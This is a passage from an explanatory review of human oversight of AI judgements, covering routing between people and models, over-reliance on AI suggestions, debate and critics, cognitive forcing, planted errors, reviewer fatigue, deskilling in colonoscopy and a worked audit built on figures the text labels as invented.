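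On the 952 questions reserved for testing, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the model alone. The study was far too small to confirm a gain of that size. Its estimated chance of detecting one was 5.4%, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive if routing had no effect.

Even perfect routing could have helped on only the 8.9% of questions that people got right and the model got wrong. The rules that Xu and colleagues tested captured less than a twentieth of that.

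Shi and colleagues looked for tasks where people had more room to improve on AI judgements. Their 3,957 items came from eight datasets, most of them closely related to AI safety, with tasks such as judging whether a household robot should carry out a task or whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so accuracy would have reached 78.0% if every item had been routed to whichever of the two judged it correctly, where either did.

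| Test | People | Model | Best routing achieved | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 952 test items | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | About 78% |
| Shi and colleagues, 3,163 test items, Sonnet and unaided people | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

The gain of about one point in the second row was statistically significant, but it comes from one of the more successful pairings. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of rescaling confidence, and pairing of people with a model. On average, these scored 0.3 points below the better single source, even with the best rule for each combination chosen after seeing the test results. A developer who had to choose a rule in advance would probably have done worse.

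Some routers almost always made the same choice between person and model. One, trained on past answers by people and by Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, chose Gemini for every test item, so it missed all 418 cases where people could have corrected Gemini. Reading a model's internal activations did not solve the problem either. On Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose internals the team could inspect, no method consistently beat the better of the person and the model.

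Perfect routing also overstates what a real router could achieve. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each will be right half the time, but a perfect router choosing between their answers would be right 75% of the time. No real router could gain those extra 25 points, because nothing distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Part of the 12.7% must come from the same kind of luck.

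A comparison with a second model suggests that the potential gain from adding people isn't all luck. On the test items, perfect routing between Sonnet and Gemini would reach 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and people. Gemini was about as accurate as the human committees, but its mistakes overlapped more with Sonnet's. People were particularly useful on the household robot tasks. Among tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, they correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that they accepted. People were also more cautious in general, and wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted.

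The tasks were unusually favourable to people, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70% and rejected two monitoring tasks on which it scored about 96%. Across everything an AI rater might judge, people would probably correct it on fewer than 12.7% of items.

### When help makes people repeat the model's errors

Both later studies also tried to improve people's judgements before routing them. On questions where the model had low confidence, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Average human accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

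Most of that improvement came from people adopting the model's correct answers. Their accuracy, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 44% to 61% on questions the model got right, but only from about 19% to 25% on those it got wrong. The second rise could easily be due to chance. People also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. People add nothing by agreeing with the model when a router can already choose its answer.

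Shi and colleagues tried to avoid this anchoring by showing three candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence, but it didn't work. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on a deception task and 16% on a task of judging which reply a user would prefer. The preferred answer may have had the most persuasive explanation, or the raters may have independently made the same mistake as the model.

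With this help, committees were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unaided committees. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, close to the unaided 62.5%, because they did better on the items that Sonnet got right. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would hardly notice the difference, but people would now correct Sonnet on about 7% of all items instead of 12.7%, and perfect routing would reach only about 72% accuracy.

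A second kind of help splits a question into subtasks so that people can concentrate on the parts where the model is unsure. Xu and colleagues found that it helped with web research and long stories, but each result came from 20 questions or fewer. On 17 questions about deceptive assistants, the majority of unaided people answered 9 correctly, while this method got none right. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced subtasks about gardening, and none required people to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

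Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model explain how each subtask helped answer the overall question. Accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong was still only 21.8%, compared with 36.2% for unaided people. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers, with little of the division of labour the method was designed to provide.

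These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the lower accuracy. The team ran each condition as a separate study, and its records don't show whether it assigned people at random. For the household robot tasks, the unaided ratings came from 11 people and the ratings with subtasks from 43, so a few unusually good or bad raters could have affected the result. The models that helped people also lacked web search, which Sonnet and Gemini had when they answered the factual tasks for comparison. This may explain part of the drop on those tasks. Still, the pattern matches the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found when they showed people verdicts with reasoning.

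### Why did routing work for fact-checking?

In the fact-checking study, the model's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, so good calibration is one possible explanation. But calibration isn't enough for routing, which needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right on 69% of questions and reports 69% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't show which cases to hand over.

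Researchers use the AUC to measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, with 0.5 being no better than chance. On deception tasks, Xu and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.5 for every confidence measure they tried. Shi and colleagues found values of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Rescaling the confidence scores improved calibration but did not reliably make errors easier to identify.

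If a system sends people only the cases where the model is unsure, they never see its confident errors. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people judged correctly, and a router based on agreement between its answers left all 39 with the model. Even in the successful fact-checking study, about 125 of the model's 236 errors were on sentences that were not sent to people.

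In the broader study by Xu and colleagues, better confidence scores alone would not have been enough to make deferring to people useful. The best confidence measure had an AUC of about 0.8 across the whole benchmark. But on the 122 low-confidence test questions, a majority vote of people was right 35.2% of the time and the model 37.7%, so the questions that were hard for the model were hard for people too. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people clearly beat the model on the deferred sentences.

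The type of task partly explains this difference between the studies. People can look up a fact they don't know, but a search engine is less useful for a difficult logic puzzle. In Xu and colleagues' study, routing to unaided people gained 1.6 points on web research questions, at most 1.1 on graduate-level science and nothing on the other tasks. In Shi and colleagues' study, routing between Sonnet and unaided people gained up to 5 points on web research and 1.5 on cultural knowledge.

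Yet people don't always improve much on AI judgements, even in factual tasks. Gemini alone was right on 89.2% of the same web research questions, and adding unaided people raised that by at most 0.4 points. Sonnet with people reached 86.2%, so a developer using Sonnet would have done better by switching to Gemini than by adding raters.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a router could assign questions to people or AI based on the type of task. They gave a language model written rules based on the earlier findings by Xu and colleagues, such as sending people questions they could answer with a web search. The router received only the question. Its average score was about a point lower than that of the AI system alone, though this difference could be due to chance. It did better than the AI system at detecting deception but worse on cultural knowledge. Broad rules about what people are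 good at may therefore be too crude, or may not carry over to new datasets and models.

People were already better than the model on the deferred sentences without seeing evidence, so evidence can't explain the original routing gain. Along with practice, it may explain part of the further rise to 91.3%. Neither later study tested this explanation or tried showing quotations without an answer on other kinds of task, because both showed people candidate answers or answered subtasks.

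Giving raters evidence without the model's judgement would be harder outside fact-checking. When a rater has to spot a deceptive assistant, most of the evidence is in the conversation itself. A model could highlight the message in which the assistant asks for a password, without saying whether the request is suspicious. But its choice of what to highlight could still steer the rater, and a model that missed the deception would probably highlight the wrong passage.

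Part of the fact-checking gain may also come from testing the threshold on the same sentences used to choose it, which the later studies avoided. The threshold worked again with new ratings in the third wave, so luck in the ratings probably doesn't explain the gain, but nobody has tested the threshold on new sentences. The best-supported explanation is that people were still better than the model where it was unsure, and its confidence was reliable enough to identify those cases.

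### AI critics and debates

An AI critic points out problems in an output and leaves the final judgement to a person. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which writes critiques of computer code. According to Shi and colleagues, CriticGPT achieved augmentation without synergy, meaning that people performed better with it than on their own, but a person and CriticGPT together did no better than CriticGPT alone.

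Reviewers can often check a critique, which gives it an advantage over a bare verdict. If a critic claims that a program crashes when a list is empty, the reviewer can run the program on an empty list. But a critic that reports more problems may describe more bugs that don't exist as well as finding more real ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that a critic and a person together might be harder to fool, since a model trained to satisfy the critic would also have to get past a person with different weaknesses.

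In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped each side would expose the other's mistakes, so the judge would only have to assess the criticism instead of solving the whole problem.

The experiments that Jain and colleagues review give this idea limited support. Debate helped when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, such as the contents of a document only they had read. When they had no such advantage, judges gained little, and more rounds of argument brought no further improvement. Some of the judges were language models, so the results are weaker evidence about people. In two experiments with human judges, published by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, neither one nor two rounds of debate helped people answer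 hard reading questions.

The fact-checking study also tested a one-round debate. Raters saw the model's best arguments for and against a sentence's accuracy side by side, each with search results and quotations. Their accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters didn't over-rely on the model in this format, but the debate also didn't help them when the model's own verdict was right.

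This was a weak test of debate. Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and the debate gave raters twice as much text to read as the next longest display, so they may have ignored it. Raters could also search the web themselves, which reduced the debaters' advantage in knowledge. A fairer test would use trained debaters, short arguments, and questions whose answers people can't easily look up.

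## Which changes to the workflow improve human oversight?

Raters in a study by Jain and colleagues did better when shown only evidence than when shown the model's reasoning and verdicts. A team can also wait to show people the model's answer until they have thought about the case.

### Asking people to answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and pushes a person to reason about the case. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

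In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. In the forcing designs, they either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

| Design | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
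| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, participants' accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. They apparently rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain from cases where it was wrong. A team might still accept this trade-off if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

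The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short wait. Buçinca and colleagues did not report the time per decision, but a 30-second wait alone would add more than eight hours to 1,000 cases.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across all designs, higher trust and liking went with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A team that chooses a design by user satisfaction could therefore pick one that encourages over-reliance.

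Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Cognitive forcing lowered over-reliance from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy it more, and from 50% to 37% among the rest. The second drop was not statistically significant. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 percentage points in the first group and 17 in the second. But only the first group improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

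Later evidence on whether people should answer before seeing the AI's answer is mixed. In Orson Xu's research on skin conditions, answering first seemed to make physicians less likely to defer to the AI. But the 70 clinicians who worked with a language model did no better when they saw its opinion after giving their own than when they saw it first. CORA's users all answered first and still abandoned some correct answers.

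*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing and warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forms of cognitive forcing only where they are likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI is uncertain.

### Teaching people where the model fails

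Onboarding, a training stage before the work begins, can help people decide which suggestions to reject by showing them where the model tends to fail. Forcing people to think doesn't give them this information.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) assumes that people judge a new case by remembering similar ones. For example, someone who has seen the model misread one sports table would distrust it on others. A program based on this assumption chooses a small set of teaching examples. The trainee judges each example in a setting like the real job, then gets feedback. Only about half of the trained participants correctly worked out where the AI failed, and their performance improved.

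Describing the AI's weak spots in words might help more people learn them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) searched past cases for groups in which people should have relied on the AI differently. A language model then described each group, and the team taught people these descriptions as rules. A fact-checker might learn to check the model's verdicts on sports tables but accept those on birth dates. In user studies on detecting objects in images and answering questions, the method could make people and AI more accurate together.

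To find the model's weak spots, a team needs past cases with known answers and a record of when people relied on the model. The team has to repeat this work after each model update, because people who learned the old model's weak spots may distrust the new one in the wrong places. If a program can recognise sports tables, a simpler option is to have it send them all to a person without showing the model's verdict, so that nobody has to remember the rule.

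Training could also address the double counting that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found among radiologists. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring suggested either teaching people to combine overlapping evidence or training AI systems to look for information that people miss. The second approach would make the AI's advice more independent of what the person already knows, even if it made the AI less accurate on its own.

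### Predicting the best division of work from one experiment

A team has to decide which cases to automate, which to send to people, and how much of the model's output to reveal to them. Testing every combination would take too many experiments. For tasks with two possible answers, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows how to predict the results from a single experiment.

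Suppose the task is to label statements true or false. The method has five steps:

1. Use past cases to calibrate the AI's probabilities.
2. Show people the AI's probability, x, on a random set of statements and record how often they label them correctly. Their accuracy at each probability is V(x).
3. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Automate the statements on which the AI does better.
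4. For the rest, calculate whether people would do better with the exact probability, a rougher signal or no signal. A rough signal counts as the average probability of the statements that share it.
5. Multiply the accuracy at each probability by how common that probability is, and add up the results.

The team ran the first experiment in July 2024 with 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. Here are four points on the curve that the team estimated:

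| AI's probability that a statement is true | AI's accuracy alone | People's accuracy when shown the probability | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | Automate |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Ask a person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Ask a person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | Automate |

The curve is lowest near the middle and rises towards both ends, so revealing the probability helps. With equal numbers of statements from the first and last rows, people who see the exact probabilities get about 76% right on average. If they see only the average probability, 52.5%, the curve predicts about 63%.

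Overall, people who saw the AI's probabilities were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone. They were more accurate than the AI on statements where its confidence was low, but less accurate where it was high. The best policy was to automate statements the AI rated below 33% or above 69% and give people the rest with the AI's probability.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
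| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest with the AI's probability | 75.1% |
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% |
| People decide everything with the exact probability | 73.5% |
| People decide everything with one of three signals | 73.2% |
| People decide everything unaided | 67.3% |

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, tested every policy except full automation on new participants in September 2024. Their preregistered target was 2,000 people, each judging eight statements under each policy. All five results fell within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions, and no gap was significant at the 1% level. The method got the overall pattern right, but it can't reliably rank policies with similar predicted results, because an error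 of 1.6 points is as large as the predicted advantage of the best policy over giving people every statement with the AI's exact probability.

Once the AI decides the cases it is confident about, showing people its probability on the rest barely helps, because their accuracy is nearly the same whether that probability is 33% or 69%. This is consistent with the radiology study, whose results favor deferral over assistance.

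People lost accuracy mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on statements when the AI's prediction was certain than when its probability was 50%, but Agarwal and colleagues found that this only slightly reduced the quality of people's information.

The method assumes that people respond only to the probability they see, regardless of how the team selected the cases behind it. This assumption can fail when people and the AI have the same information. If the AI gives 50% because the evidence is unclear, people will be guessing too. But if a program mixes obviously true and obviously false statements and reports their average as 50%, people could get every one right. People's judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated in this experiment (0.13 to 0.20), but the correlation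 could be much stronger when a radiologist and an AI system read the same X-ray.

The first experiment was also large, with about 585 hours of judging. An organisation whose staff already see calibrated probabilities could use its existing records instead.

In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model. The best policy would still send a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The prediction assumes that people would do as well as before at each probability, but they might do worse, because statements that a better model cannot classify confidently may also be harder for people.

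### Planting known errors

At airports, a system called threat image projection adds recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Screening officers get feedback after spotting one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require such systems and that airports also use them to identify officers who miss too many threats.

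Planted errors could improve attention by making real ones seem less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by having students search for a T or an O among similar letters. One version of an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants mixed 50 extra screens, each containing a target and followed by feedback, with 150 ordinary ones. Participants found 75.6% of the targets on the ordinary screens in this version, compared with 68.0% without the extra screens. False alarms did not rise significantly.

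The eye tracking showed that participants looked sooner at letters that resembled the target planted most often, but did not examine more letters before giving up. Similarly, a team that plants only invented citations in AI output may train reviewers to look for those and not for faulty arithmetic. In another of the experiments, planting only one kind of target brought no benefit for the other kind. A team should therefore plant a changing mix of errors that its model has made.

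In these experiments, the extra screens added a third more work and raised the share of screens with a target from 20% to 40%. A team whose model makes one error in 1,000 outputs could plant another 20 errors for every 1,000 outputs, but errors would still make up about 2% of the total. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether such a small increase helps.

Planting errors in a model's output can help measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, which is hard to learn from real errors because they are rare. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the fake threats inserted into X-ray images of baggage to test screeners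 sometimes look unrealistic. The software must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on the output.

Becker and colleagues list several other remedies for missed rare targets that failed, including showing people which parts of the image they had not looked at, splitting the image in two, and making people wait before answering. The evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher helps.

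### Limiting reviewing time and volume

A reviewer who has three hours a day and needs two minutes to check a case properly can check 90 cases. If the system sends 150, the reviewer must either spend only 72 seconds on each or leave 60 waiting. A team can avoid this by sending only the 90 cases that a person is likely to improve most.

The best length for a reviewing session is less clear. Mackworth's participants missed more signals after half an hour, and the testers of Anthropic's coding agent refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests. A break after 30 minutes or 50 cases is a reasonable starting point, though neither study tested whether shorter sessions would prevent the decline. A team can check this limit by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in a session.

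If a team limits how much people review, it also needs to limit how much the AI system produces or decide which outputs can go unreviewed. At the software company He and colleagues followed, people reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew much faster. If the company slowed the AI system down, it would lose some of the extra output it adopted the system for.

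### Keeping skills alive

A reviewer who always works with a model may get worse at doing the task alone, and then become less able to notice the model's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in 2021 and 2022. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the results for colonoscopies performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

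This was a before-and-after comparison, so factors other than AI may have changed, such as the season or the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

A newer Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

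| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end, but the confidence interval runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a moderate loss is possible. By the last period, the less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice in the study, which could have hidden a loss.

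Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

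Other evidence is more reassuring but no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though growing experience could also explain that. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six people.

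A common suggestion is to have people do some cases without the model. The Polish doctors did this throughout, so if AI caused their decline, some unaided practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Unaided cases still let an organisation check whether performance has dropped. A clinic would need about 820 colonoscopies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 22%, so it could monitor its doctors as a group but would struggle to monitor them individually.

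### A worked audit of one review step

Suppose a reviewer sees every verdict from a fact-checking model and can change it. To find out whether the review helps, the organisation takes a random sample of 1,000 reviewed statements. For each one, it records the model's confidence, the verdict before and after review, and the minutes the reviewer spent. Experts who see neither verdict then determine the right answer.

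Here are invented results, divided at a confidence level that the organisation chose in advance:

| | Confidence below 70% | Confidence 70% or higher | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Model right before review | 130 | 770 | 900 |
| Errors corrected | 27 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 30 of 100 |
| Right answers spoiled | 8 of 130 | 28 of 770 | 36 of 900 |
| Change in right answers | +19 | −25 | −6 |
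| Minutes per statement | 3 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Hours of review | 10 | 23.3 | 33.3 |

The reviewer corrected 30% of the model's errors and changed 4% of its right answers to wrong ones. The first rate is 7.5 times the second, but it would have to be 9 times as high to break even with a model that is 90% accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the overall change runs from about 22 fewer right answers to 10 more, so chance could explain the small loss. Even at the top of that interval, each extra right answer would take more than three hours of work.

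The results for each confidence level suggest that the reviewer should check only the 200 uncertain statements. With this change, 919 of the 1,000 final verdicts would be right instead of 894, and the review would take 10 hours, or about 32 minutes for each answer gained. The organisation should then test the new arrangement on fresh statements, partly because the reviewer may behave differently when every case is doubtful.

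Before the organisation drops review of the confident verdicts, it should look at the three errors the reviewer corrected among them. If each error would have done more than about nine times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the three corrections outweigh the 28 spoiled answers. Three errors are too few for a firm conclusion, so the organisation could plant more errors of the same kind and see how many the reviewer catches.

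Other results would call for different changes:

| Result | Likely problem | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers correct few errors and spend only seconds on each case | They aren't really checking | Fewer cases per reviewer, with planted errors |
| They correct few errors despite spending several minutes | They can't tell right from wrong verdicts | Better evidence, or a reviewer with more expertise |
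| They judge cases better when the model's verdict is hidden | The verdict is misleading them | An answer from the reviewer before the verdict appears |
| They spoil many confident, correct verdicts | They trust their own judgement too much | Automation of those cases |

The organisation should remove the review step if it brings no worthwhile gain at any confidence level, redesigns have failed to change that, and the reviewer serves no other purpose, such as hearing appeals. It should repeat the audit after each major model update because the break-even ratio rises with the model's accuracy, from 9 at 90% to 19 at 95%.
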